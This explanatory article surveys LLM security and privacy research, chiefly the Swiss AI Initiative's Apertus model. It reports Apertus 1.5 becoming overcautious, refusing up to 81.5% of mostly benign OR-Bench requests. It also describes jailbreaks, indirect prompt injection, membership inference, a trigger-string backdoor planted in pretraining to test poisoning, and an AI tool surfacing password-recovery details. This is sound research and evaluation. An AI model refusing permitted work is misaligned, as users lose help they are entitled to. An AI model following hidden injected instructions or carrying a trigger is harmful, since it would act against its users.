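# Red teaming and privacy research on large language models in academic AI programmes

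## What this research covers and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a huge body of text, much of it from the public web, and then tune it to follow instructions but refuse some of them. Security and privacy researchers study how these models behave when someone tries to make them misbehave, and what the models reveal about the people and texts in their training data. University groups do much of this work. A few belong to public programmes that train their own models, so they can inspect the data and change the training. Others build small models for this research, or study a commercial chatbot using only its replies.

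The field has three parts: security, red teaming and privacy. Security research studies what an attacker can get a model to do through hostile input, and what prevents it. Red teaming tests a model by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Privacy research studies what a model reveals about people and texts. These parts overlap because a red team may look for privacy leaks, and many security attacks aim to obtain private data.

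### Hostile input

Two kinds of attack come up constantly in this research, and they differ mainly in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model does something its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file. When a user asks an assistant to summarise the page, for example, the model follows the hidden instructions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this *indirect* prompt injection in its catalogue of attacks on AI, because it also uses "prompt injection" for attacks in which users override the instructions that an application's developer gave the model.

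Prompt injection works because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. NIST likens the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which text entered in a web form runs as a database command. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent prompt injection, because the injected request can be an ordinary one. A request to forward a file, for example, is harmful only when it comes from the wrong person.

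Researchers discussed how to test for such weaknesses at a seminar held from 9 to 14 November 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues, collects the reports of the seminar's six working groups. The group on benchmarks described a loop: researchers specify a test, someone breaks the system, someone else patches it, and the next attack targets the patch. Language models speed up this loop. The same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, and replacing the model underneath a defence with its successor can change the result without any new idea. Test scenarios also end up in the training data of later models, so a better score may mean only that the model was trained on the test. The group wants attacks that break defences in general and defences that are secure by design, and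 it expects both to require varied, realistic test environments that keep changing. Until those exist, a red-teaming result applies only to the version of the model tested and the attacks tried.

### The probability of a passage

Much of the privacy research relies on calculating the probability that a model will produce a specific piece of text. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far, and the software around it picks one. *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, gives a made-up example. After the prompt "My favorite sandwich is", the model gives "peanut" a probability of 20%. With "peanut" in place it gives "butter" 90%, then "and" 80%, then "jelly" 70%. Multiplying these gives the probability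 of the continuation "peanut butter and jelly", which is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.1008, or about 10%.

For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ the general rule is

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". Researchers mostly work with logarithms, since sums are easier to handle than products of tiny numbers. The *loss* on a token is minus the logarithm of its probability: close to zero for a token that the model rated as near certain, large for one that it rated as unlikely. The four sandwich tokens have losses of 1.61, 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36, about 2.3 in all, and e to the power of −2.3 is again about 0.1.

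A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, point out that if every token in a 50-token continuation has a probability of 90%, the whole continuation has a probability of only about 0.5%. At 100 tokens it is under 0.003%. A long passage therefore rarely has a noticeable probability, and when one does, the usual explanation is memorisation, meaning that the model holds information about a specific training text and so gives that text an unusually high probability. Training-data extraction means getting the model to output text it has memorised, which researchers had done by 2021. Cooper and colleagues explain that memorisation is the broader idea, because a model can hold a text that nobody has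 yet extracted.

A text can also get a high probability because it is easy to predict, as a list of the months is for any model. Researchers therefore often compare the text's probability with the one assigned by a reference model, a similar model trained without that text. This comparison is a common basis for membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Texts that were in the data are called members, and all others are called non-members. Membership inference is older than language models and began with genetic data.

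Further training can lower a model's loss almost as much on similar texts it has never seen as on the training texts themselves. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) further trained an existing model, Pythia-2.8B, on 10,000 texts in the style of online lessons and compared it with the original. Average loss per token fell by 0.393 on the training texts and by 0.331 on similar texts the model had never seen. Most of the improvement came from adapting to the genre, so an attack has to identify individual training texts from the remaining difference, which averages 0.062 per token.

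### What a model takes in, and what can leak

The seminar's privacy group, six researchers from Microsoft and four European universities, went through the stages at which a model takes in data.

Pretraining, the main training on bulk text, takes in a great deal of personal information. The group thought it debatable whether a leak counts as a violation if people published the information themselves. But much personal information was put online without the person's consent, or the person took it down after a developer had copied it. People can rarely check whether a model was trained on their information because, as *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) notes, the developers of most leading systems do not disclose where their training data came from.

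Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised collection of data, such as medical notes, bank transactions or customer chats. This data is more sensitive than the original training data, and because there is less of it, each record can have a greater effect on the model.

Sensitive information can also enter a model through the prompt, where a company may put confidential instructions or private documents for the length of a conversation. This does not change the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, but the text can still appear in later replies. The group considered this particularly hard to prevent.

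Agents, which are models that can open files and operate other software, create a risk that data will leave the system. Privacy and security overlap here because a prompt injection can make an agent act against its user's interests. It also becomes unclear what the system has stored, for how long, and whether deleting data actually removes it.

All of these stages raise the question of what needs protecting. The group considered protecting a single document, everything belonging to one user, or a secret that several users share. The choice matters because if a phone number appears in a hundred people's emails, hiding the influence of any one email does not hide the number.

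The group also considered models as privacy attackers. A model with web access can link a LinkedIn profile to anonymous posts, or guess at somebody's health, finances or politics from scattered pieces of information. Each piece may be public, but combining them used to take a person a lot of work. In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) show a case in which ChatGPT's research tool searched a web page's code and found a comment containing the name of somebody's cat, which is the kind of detail people use to recover passwords.

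The same ability to use context could make models good defenders. They might strip a document of identifying details that fixed rules would miss, or notice an attempt to smuggle data out. The group treated this as a hope more than a result, since nobody has settled what privacy means for systems that generate text or how to build safeguards that attackers cannot bypass.

Research effort is very uneven across these risks. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorisation or with cryptographic protection for chats. The remaining 8% covered leaks through agents, guesses about personal attributes and the piecing together of public facts. They think this seriously misjudges where the harm lies. Part of the explanation may be that researchers can check a memorised text against the training data, but often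 cannot check a model's guess about a stranger's health.

### What researchers can get hold of

The answer key is only useful to those who can see it, and access varies enormously.

| What the researcher has | What it lets the researcher establish |
|---|---|
| Text output only | That a jailbreak works, or that a passage comes out; roughly how often, by repeated sampling |
| Token probabilities | The exact probability of a passage, however small; membership scores based on loss |
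| Weights | The same for any text, without the company's filters; what happens inside the model; how it behaves after further training |
| Training data | Whether a text was in the data, and how many times; which membership guesses were right |
| Control over training | What difference a text or a protective measure made, by training with and without it |

Researchers who have a model's token probabilities can calculate a passage's probability directly instead of sampling text repeatedly. Sampling can just about find a passage with a probability of 0.1%, which turns up about once in a thousand attempts, but some 50-token passages would take more than 10 million billion attempts, according to Understanding AI. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that outsiders studying the most powerful models normally have access only to text. By mid-2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had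 been making probabilities harder to get.

Access to a model's weights also helps red teams, because they can intervene inside the model as well as question it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, cite work in which such interventions uncovered dangerous abilities that question-and-answer tests had missed entirely. If tests without internal access find no dangerous abilities, that is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Outside evaluators may also have little time. They had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

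A researcher who finds that a model can reproduce a novel cannot tell from the weights whether the developer trained it on the book or on thousands of web pages that quote it. Finding out requires the training data, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to that data as highly limited. Even with the data, it is hard to tell whether repetition caused the model to memorise a text, because texts that occur a hundred times on the web differ in other ways from texts that occur once. Researchers who control the training can insert a text a known number of times and see what changes, but they usually have to work with much smaller models.

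Many papers sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they define these terms differently. For Charnock and colleagues, grey-box access includes token probabilities and some of the model's internal activity. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to the logs, prompts and tool records of a company that runs somebody else's model. Readers can therefore learn very little from the term "grey-box test" unless the testers list what they had access to.

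### Error rates, and why a good average can mislead

A membership test gives every text a score, and the researcher flags each text above some threshold as a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members that are flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that are flagged. A stricter threshold lowers both. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises performance over all thresholds as the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

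Suppose there are 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Every member scores 6. Of the non-members, 900 score 3, and the other 100 score 9 because they are standard legal notices that any model predicts easily. A member outscores a non-member in 90% of pairs, so the AUC is 0.9, which looks excellent. With the threshold at 5, the test flags every member and the 100 notices, giving a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Lowering the false-positive rate requires a higher threshold, but at 7 the test still flags all 100 notices and flags no members.

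A membership inference test can do better than chance on average without reliably identifying any training example. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried the simplest test, which labels an example a member of the training data if the model's loss on it is low. On an image classifier, the test was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members, but it found no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Conversely, a test that recognises one member in a thousand with certainty and guesses about the rest exposes somebody, even though its AUC is 0.5005, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, and many later papers do.

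Chen and colleagues' test reached an AUC of 0.837 on the lesson-style texts. It found 14.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 2.6% at 0.1%.

What a flag is worth also depends on how common members are among the texts under test. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, use a formula for precision, the share of flagged texts that really are members:

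precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here p is the share of members among the texts, and TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. With a TPR of 14.6% and an FPR of 1%, 94% of the flags are correct if half the texts are members, 62% if a tenth are, and 13% if one in a hundred is. Jebreel and colleagues want at least 95% of flags to be correct when a tenth of the texts are members, because below that anyone can plausibly deny that a flagged record was in the data. They reviewed tests on classifiers and concluded that membership inference is a weak threat to privacy under realistic conditions. That seems fair if the aim is to prove something about one person's record. A less accurate test is enough for comparing two ways of training a model, because errors on single texts matter less when a researcher averages over thousands of them.

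Chen and colleagues also had favourable conditions, because the model made three training passes over a small collection. A text in a pretraining corpus is much harder to detect. For *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), researchers trained thousands of models of up to a billion parameters to give the tests far better reference models than an outsider could expect to have. Even so, the AUC stayed below 0.7 on models trained in a practical way.

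## How the Swiss AI Initiative organises security work and tests its model

Some university researchers in Switzerland control the training of a large model, which is rare in academia. ETH Zurich and EPFL, the country's two federal institutes of technology, jointly lead the Swiss AI Initiative. This public research programme trains models on Alps, a national supercomputer with more than 10,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. The programme's language model, Apertus, is fully open, so anyone can get the weights, the code, and the training data or the means to rebuild it.

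### Leads, committees and computing time

The Swiss AI Initiative's first phase ran until September 2024 with more than 10 million GPU hours, equal to roughly six weeks on the whole machine. Five domain projects, or "verticals", built models for the sciences, health, education, climate and sustainability, and robotics with first-person vision. Shared research areas, or "horizontals", worked on problems common to all five. The initiative counted five horizontals but listed six: the fundamentals of large models, human-AI alignment, "LLM security, red teaming & privacy", multimodal models, tools for scaling, and advanced language models. Carmela Troncoso of EPFL and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich led the security area.

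A Scientific Steering Committee, on which the two universities have equal votes, appoints the leads, decides on resources and sets the strategy. Three of its four listed members, Martin Jaggi, Antoine Bosselut and Ana Klimovic, also led horizontals, and Jaggi and Bosselut led the one for advanced language models. Neither security lead sat on the committee. This is normal for a research programme, but it gives the model's developers more formal say over computing time than the security researchers who test it.

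In January 2024, during the first phase, Troncoso and Tramèr also became academic leads of a pilot red-teaming network. The Swiss foreign ministry and the ETH AI Center launched it in Davos, as Microsoft (2024) reported when its Swiss branch joined. The organisers described the 12 founding members as major tech companies. The members included AWS, IBM, Cohere, Hugging Face and SAP, but also the drug maker Roche, Zurich Insurance and the Global Fund, which finances health programmes. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were not among them.

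Under the plan, companies would give the researchers scenarios and threat models (descriptions of who might attack a system and how). The researchers would try the attacks, and members would see the results before the public, giving them time to fix the faults. The findings would also go into a shared database of attacks and defences. This would give the researchers realistic targets, though the companies would choose which scenarios to share.

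The Swiss AI Initiative's *All Projects* page lists 17 projects with grants of computing time. None has the old security area's name or is led by Troncoso. The closest match is COMPL-AI++, an evaluation framework for "LLM safety and compliance" led by Tramèr and Martin Vechev, also of ETH Zurich. The original COMPL-AI turns the EU AI Act's requirements into benchmarks, so developers can measure properties that the law describes only in general terms, such as robustness, privacy and fairness. Robert West at EPFL leads another project, on a safer way to pretrain models.

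### What security researchers did on Apertus

The initiative released Apertus in September 2025 in two sizes, 8B and 70B, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, according to *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). An appendix to the paper groups the contributors by area, listing Tramèr as an adviser and two other ETH Zurich security researchers, Michael Aerni and Javier Rando, under pretraining data. Andrei Kucharavy and Alexander Sternfeld, from the applied-sciences university HES-SO Valais-Wallis, worked on evaluations. Troncoso is not among the authors.

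Security researchers worked on the training data because the team used it for an experiment. The team planted a small amount of artificial text in the data to study memorisation, which a later section covers, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in training data to change how the model behaves. Both parts of the experiment build on earlier papers by Aerni, Rando and Tramèr.

The poisoning experiment had two parts. For the first, the team made up false facts about Pokémon, wrote 50 documents stating each one, and mixed them in with whatever correct information the web already supplied. The documents were fan-site posts, chats with an assistant, and dense paragraphs that repeated the claim in different words. For the second, the team wrote 50 conversations in which a user asks a question in English, adds a fixed string of characters, and gets an answer in German. Each conversation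 went into the data twice.

The team planted harmless behaviours only during pretraining, to test whether they would survive post-training, the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It chose behaviours that later training could easily overwrite. Researchers had rarely been able to test this before, because few academics could run a large model's training from start to finish. The planted documents are public, so outsiders can test the released models.

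### Harmful requests: HarmBench

The main security test of the finished model was HarmBench, a standard set of requests that a model ought to refuse. According to *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment* (Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), 80 of HarmBench's 320 prompts concern copyright, 54 misinformation, 53 illegal acts, 52 cybercrime, 42 chemical or biological harm, 21 harassment and 18 other harm. The tester sends each prompt to the model, and a second model, the classifier, determines whether the reply does what the prompt asked. The attack success rate is the share of replies that do, so lower is better.

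The Apertus team ran HarmBench in two forms. Direct requests ask for the harmful thing outright. Human-written jailbreaks, which Hernández-Cano and colleagues call the most basic kind, reword the same request. They tested Apertus beside 11 other fully open models and seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download but whose developers keep the training data back. A selection:

| Model | Type | Overall | Direct requests | Human-written jailbreaks |
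|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Fully open | 31.9% | 10.3% | 36.2% |
| Apertus 8B | Fully open | 35.2% | 16.2% | 39.0% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Fully open | 22.5% | 9.7% | 25.1% |
| EuroLLM 22B | Fully open | 8.0% | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| Marin 8B | Fully open | 5.1% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 38.8% | 24.7% | 41.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open-weight | 49.4% | 29.1% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Open-weight | 10.6% | 13.1% | 10.1% |

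The jailbreak versions carry about five times as much weight as the direct requests, so the overall score of 31.9% mostly reflects how Apertus handles jailbreaks. On direct requests, the 70B model did better than Llama and Gemma and about as well as OLMo. Overall, eight of the 11 other fully open models had a lower attack success rate.

A model can score low without refusing. A quarter of the prompts concern copyright, and a model cannot reproduce a text it has not memorised. The team trained Apertus to avoid memorising text, so it may have passed some of these prompts without refusing them.

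### Twelve languages and a manual check

Most safety research is in English, and translating a harmful request into another language is a known way around a model's refusals, which matters for a model trained on 1,811 languages. The team therefore ran LinguaSafe, a benchmark with five categories of harm in 12 languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Czech, English, Hungarian, Korean, Malay, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese. It weights each failure by severity, and lower scores are better.

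For the 70B model, scores on crime ranged from 38.1 in Vietnamese to 44.0 in Korean, while scores on misuse stayed between 40.6 and 42.4 in every language. Fairness was the worst category in most languages, with scores from 50.0 to 57.8, the highest in English. The average across the five categories was between 46.6 and 48.9 in every language, with English near the top of that range. The 8B model was slightly worse almost everywhere.

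So Apertus showed no sign of being safer in English than in the other languages, but it was not especially safe in any of them. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the average scores of open-weight models at 21 to 45, though LinguaSafe's developers calculated theirs slightly differently. Hernández-Cano's team also lists LinguaSafe among the safety tools in which it found problems, and the 12 languages are a small sample of the 149 in the post-training data alone.

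The team then tested both models by hand on problems known to be hard for language models. Testers looked at weapons of mass destruction and explosives, dual-use knowledge, medical disinformation, and claims about private individuals. They also looked at influence campaigns in languages with little online text, because a model that writes such languages well gives propagandists an ability they previously lacked. The testers saw room for improvement but nothing that justified delaying the release. The team released the model with a public page on the code-sharing site GitHub where anyone can report bad outputs.

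### Whether to train for jailbreak resistance

The jailbreak scores reflect a decision by Hernández-Cano and colleagues not to try to make Apertus resist jailbreaks. Their main reason was that anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. They cite R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that the company Perplexity retrained to answer questions the original avoided. They also argue that a model tuned hard for safety becomes less useful. In their view, jailbreak resistance "must be delegated to guardrails in production", meaning filters added by whoever runs the model. The team concentrated instead on the training data, removing toxic text, personal information and pages whose owners had opted out.

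The argument about weights is sound for attackers who have the weights and know how to retrain a model. But many people use Apertus through a service run by someone else. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, the announcement of the next version, mentions an in-house translation service in the canton of Ticino and a newsroom tool at the Basel news site Bajour. Users of such services cannot change the weights, but they could paste in a jailbreak they found online. Built-in refusals would stop some of those attempts without the operator having to do anything.

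The HarmBench results also suggest that such training can work. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded 36.2% of the time against Apertus 70B, but only 10.1% against Qwen2.5 72B and 8.5% against EuroLLM 22B, although anyone can retrain those two models too. HarmBench does not measure how often models refuse harmless requests, so it is unclear whether the more resistant models also refuse more of those.

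Filtering the training data did not keep hazardous knowledge out of Apertus. The filters looked for toxicity, personal details and opt-outs, and a chemistry text can pass all three. *Is Swiss LLM Ready for Enterprise Adoption*, a test of Apertus by the company LatticeFlow AI, nevertheless describes the approach as filtering out dangerous data before the model can learn from it. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge with four options per question, the original 70B model scored 54.9%, according to *Apertus 1.5*, the technical report on the next version (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). Guessing would score 25%, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 57.1%.

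LatticeFlow AI found that adding guardrails to Apertus left its score for handling normal queries stable at 98.4%, which suggests that operators can add protection without annoying ordinary users. But operators have to supply the guardrails themselves. The Swiss AI Initiative's model card for the newer *Apertus-v1.5-8B* notes, in its section on data protection and copyright, that the model comes without an output filter.

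The team was right not to rely on refusals to keep dangerous abilities from a determined attacker. But that is a much weaker reason for leaving refusals out of a model that schools, newsrooms and local governments will run, some of them without a security team.

### An audit of Apertus in use at the UN

The United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC), which provides computing services to UN bodies, built a system around Apertus that answers questions about World Bank documents. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. UNICC and Jaggi's laboratory at EPFL audited the system before its public release and published the results in July 2026. EPFL (2026) presented the audit as a framework that other public bodies could adapt.

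Dandapani and colleagues call the evaluation independent, but two of them helped to build the model. Jaggi is one of the three leaders of the Apertus project, and Bettina Messmer belonged to its core team. The results are unflattering, so there is little sign that this involvement softened them. For comparison, the auditors asked OpenAI's GPT-5 the same questions in the same system.

| Test | Apertus | GPT-5 |
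|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled, HarmBench, official classifier | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| The same replies, second judge | 12.8% | 0.3% |
| Harmful requests not refused, StrongREJECT | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Off-topic questions declined | 35.0% | 86.5% |
| On-topic but unanswerable questions declined | 22.6% | 72.2% |
| Correct answers, facts from one document | 69.0% | 84.7% |
| Correct answers, mostly from several documents | 58.5% | 85.7% |
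| False premises corrected | 7.3% | 18.2% |

#### The HarmBench score

Dandapani and colleagues report an attack success rate of 2.19%, using HarmBench's prompts without any jailbreak wording. The same model's earlier score for direct requests was 10.3%. They wrongly call their result an order-of-magnitude drop from 31.9%, which they take to be the direct-request score published by the Apertus team. That figure is the overall score, which is based mostly on jailbreak attempts.

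The 2.19% is also too low because it counts unscored replies as safe. HarmBench's official classifier could not process long replies and returned errors on 47.5% of Apertus's 320 replies. It flagged seven, which is 2.19% of all 320 but about 4% of the roughly 168 it scored.

Even that is probably an underestimate, because refusals are usually short, while replies that comply may be long. The auditors had a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, judge all the replies. It flagged 41 of them, or 12.8%, including 31 on which the official classifier had failed. The second judge may be somewhat strict, since a person who checked 46 of its verdicts disagreed with four, all of which had flagged replies the person considered safe. Still, 12.8% is close to the 10.3% for the model on its own, so there is no good evidence that the surrounding system made Apertus much safer against direct requests.

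The auditors read the seven replies that the official classifier had flagged and found two clear successes for the attacker. In both, Apertus began drafting false political claims about real people. The auditors recommend a narrow safeguard against such requests and a filter that checks requests before the model answers. GPT-5's scores also need some care because it returned an empty reply to 28.8% of the prompts in StrongREJECT, another collection of harmful requests, and these counted as refusals.

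#### Wrong answers with real citations

The larger gaps mostly involved questions that the documents could not answer, rather than hostile users. UNICC wants the system to decline these questions, since it often makes up an answer otherwise. Apertus answered about two thirds of plainly off-topic trivia questions. When asked to name a character in a British sitcom, it said that the documents did not mention the name and then made one up. Off-topic trivia would be fairly easy to filter out. Unanswerable questions about World Bank business are more dangerous, because Apertus sometimes described a different project and cited a real document.

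When the documents did contain the answer, Apertus often attached correct figures to the wrong names. In one reply about climate funding, it attributed Comoros's grant to Madagascar and Mozambique's to Comoros. Automatic similarity scores barely reflected this because the reply used the right vocabulary. On that measure, Apertus came within 1.4 percentage points of GPT-5.

The last test put a false claim in each question, such as that a programme pays for off-grid as well as on-grid electricity. Apertus corrected only 7.3% of 110 such claims. This was partly because it lacked the relevant knowledge, as it could answer only 15 of the 110 questions even when the premise was true. But it still accepted the false premise in about half of those 15. The auditors also worded each question in both left-leaning and right-leaning language and found no detectable difference in how often Apertus corrected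 the claim.

The audit left out prompt injection, which AgentDojo tests (discussed in a later section), because UNICC chooses the documents itself and treats them as trustworthy. It also left out long conversations. Almost all the testing was in English, so the audit offers little guidance on the multilingual use for which the team built Apertus.

### What changed in Apertus 1.5

Apertus 1.5 continues the training of the original models and adds image and audio input. The model card released with the weights listed the safety benchmarks but gave no scores. Xu and colleagues reported the scores in October 2026. Kucharavy and Sternfeld co-wrote the report, but Tramèr, Aerni and Rando did not.

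| Test | 8B: old → new | 70B: old → new |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attack success (lower is better) | 35.2% → 26.5% | 31.9% → 29.1% |
| BBQ, social bias (higher is better) | 65.2% → 67.6% | 68.6% → 80.5% |
| ToxiGen, recognising toxic text (higher is better) | 70.4% → 81.8% | 62.5% → 86.8% |
| PolyGloToxicityPrompts, toxic output in several languages (lower is better) | 4.7% → 7.9% | 3.7% → 7.0% |
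| WMDP, hazardous knowledge (no preferred direction) | 51.4% → 53.5% | 54.9% → 56.7% |

The biggest gains are on BBQ and ToxiGen, which the team consulted while tuning the models. The 70B model barely improved on HarmBench, which the team kept aside as an independent check. The ToxiGen gains also depend on the baseline. In 2025 the team reported a score of 80.2% for the original 8B model, and against that score the new model gained 1.6 points instead of 11.4. Toxic output in several languages rose for both model sizes but remained low.

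The 8B model's HarmBench results differ sharply by type of attack. Direct requests now succeed 1.3% of the time, down from 16.2%, while human-written jailbreaks still succeed 31.5%, down from 39.0%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main defence against misuse of Apertus is the model's limited ability rather than its training to refuse. Qwen3.5 9B, an open-weight model of similar size, has an overall attack success rate of 1.6%.

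The new training also made the models refuse far more. OR-Bench is a test of requests that look harmful but mostly are not. On its hardest questions, the 8B model refused 3.6% after the first stage of post-training and 81.5% by the end. The 70B model's refusal rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Most of the increase came from a stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Some of the requests deserve a refusal, so these figures overstate the problem, but the team also found the models too cautious in its own manual tests.

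This supports the warning in 2025 that safety training would make the model less useful. It does not show that the loss was unavoidable, because Apertus 1.5 became less useful without gaining much protection from jailbreaks. The final stage of the 8B model's training, which teaches it to follow the initiative's published charter of principles, was the most directly aimed at safety. The 70B model skipped that stage, which may partly explain why its HarmBench score improved less.

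The team has also begun to test what the models can do without refusals. For each candidate, it made a version with the refusal behaviour removed, tested by hand whether that version would help with weapons, dual-use work and child sexual abuse, and gave outside evaluators access to it. A single risk that was both likely and severe could block the release. Testing this way follows from the 2025 argument that if attackers can remove the refusals, the abilities of the model without them are what matter. The team keeps the test criteria private because they could help someone with bad intentions, and provides its review on request.

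Attackers could also jailbreak the models with images. In a test, these attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time against the 8B model and 28.5% of the time against the 70B model. The rates for four other models that accept images ranged from 18.0% for Gemma 4 12B to 52.1% for EuroVLM 9B.

User reports on the first version also led the team to change its testing. The reports focused on long conversations in which the model's text broke down, particularly when people switched languages, a problem no benchmark had measured. The team added an automatic measure of repetition and now runs about 65 automated checks on every candidate before distributing it.

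## Limiting memorisation during training: Apertus

Anyone who downloads Apertus can run it without an output filter, so a filter would not stop people from extracting memorised text. The Apertus team therefore tried to limit memorisation during pretraining. It used the Goldfish loss, a change to the training objective that Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*. The team also filtered the training data and inserted passages from old books to measure how much of them the finished model would repeat.

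### Leaving some tokens out of the loss

In ordinary pretraining, the loss on a passage is the average of the losses on its N tokens:

ordinary loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Training keeps adjusting the weights to lower this average, so each repeat of a passage raises the probability of its tokens. After enough repeats, the model may continue the passage word for word.

The Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the average. A mask G gives every token a 1 or a 0, and only the tokens with a 1 count:

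Goldfish loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here |G| is the number of tokens with a 1. The model still uses the other tokens as context for predicting later ones, but it is not trained to predict them in that passage. To reproduce the passage later, it has to predict them from what it learned elsewhere, and a wrong prediction usually makes its output diverge from the original.

Apertus's mask leaves out 2% of tokens, or about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion, so a 500-token passage has about 10 untrained tokens. Suppose the model recalls the other 490 perfectly and has a 50% chance of guessing each untrained one. Its chance of reproducing the whole passage is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If the untrained tokens are easy to predict and the chance is 90% each, this rises to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The protection therefore depends heavily on which tokens are left out. It also weakens for shorter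 texts, because a 50-token passage has a 36% chance of containing no untrained tokens.

Hans and colleagues mostly used much heavier masks, which left a quarter or a third of the tokens out of the loss. In their harshest test, they trained a model with 7 billion weights on 100 Wikipedia articles 100 times. It memorised 84 of the articles with the ordinary loss and none when a quarter of the tokens were masked. In a second test, they repeated 2,000 articles 50 times within a larger body of text. With the same mask, the model first departed from an article at a masked token 81% of the time, so the method seems to work for the reason they give.

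The much lighter mask in Apertus comes from Xu's (2025) EPFL master's thesis, *Quantifying Training Data Retention in Large Language Models*, which tested the Goldfish loss on repeated book passages. A light mask wastes little training, whereas Hans and colleagues found that a model trained with a quarter of its tokens left out of the loss had to read 26.7 billion tokens to match one trained normally on 20 billion.

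### Why the mask has to stay the same

Popular texts occur many times in web data. If each copy got a new random mask, a token masked in one copy would usually be unmasked in the next. Two random 2% masks on a 500-token passage share only 0.2 masked tokens on average, so after a few copies the model would have trained on every token. Masking every fiftieth token in a document has the same problem, because the passage starts at a different position in each document.

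The solution is to let the preceding text determine the mask. A hash is a calculation that turns a piece of text into a number, and always gives the same number for the same text. The Apertus software works as follows:

1. Before training, it fills a table with random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. For each token, it takes the window of 50 tokens leading up to it and multiplies their ID numbers together.
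3. It divides the product by the size of the table and uses the remainder to pick an entry.
4. If the entry is below 0.02, it leaves the token out of the loss.

The same 50 tokens always lead to the same entry, so every exact copy of a passage has the same gaps, except in the first few dozen tokens, where the window still includes text from before the passage.

The Apertus paper is inconsistent about when the mask is sampled. Its main text describes the mask as "randomly sampled for each batch during training", and this wording remains in the conference version, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2026), *Apertus*. Sampling a new mask for each batch would defeat the method. But the algorithm in the appendix draws its random numbers once and applies the mask while preparing the data, before the first batch, and the paper's analysis of failures also describes the hashing as deterministic.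 The 50-token contexts that lead to a gap are therefore chosen at random once and then stay fixed.

The length of the window involves a trade-off. Hans and colleagues point out that a model trained with a seven-token window might never learn to finish the phrase "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power", because the gap would fall on the last word wherever the phrase appeared. They used 13 tokens. Apertus's 50-token window largely avoids this problem, because few strings of that length recur except in copies of the same text. However, a small change anywhere in the window can move the gaps.

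### The inserted passages

To test the method, the team used passages from Project Gutenberg, an online library of books that are mostly out of copyright, as a stand-in for protected books. It inserted sets of these passages into the pretraining data between 1 and 128 times and kept one set out for comparison. It then prompted the 8B and 70B base models, which had not been tuned as assistants, with the first 50 to 5,000 tokens of each passage. Each model generated the next 500 tokens, choosing the most probable token at each step.

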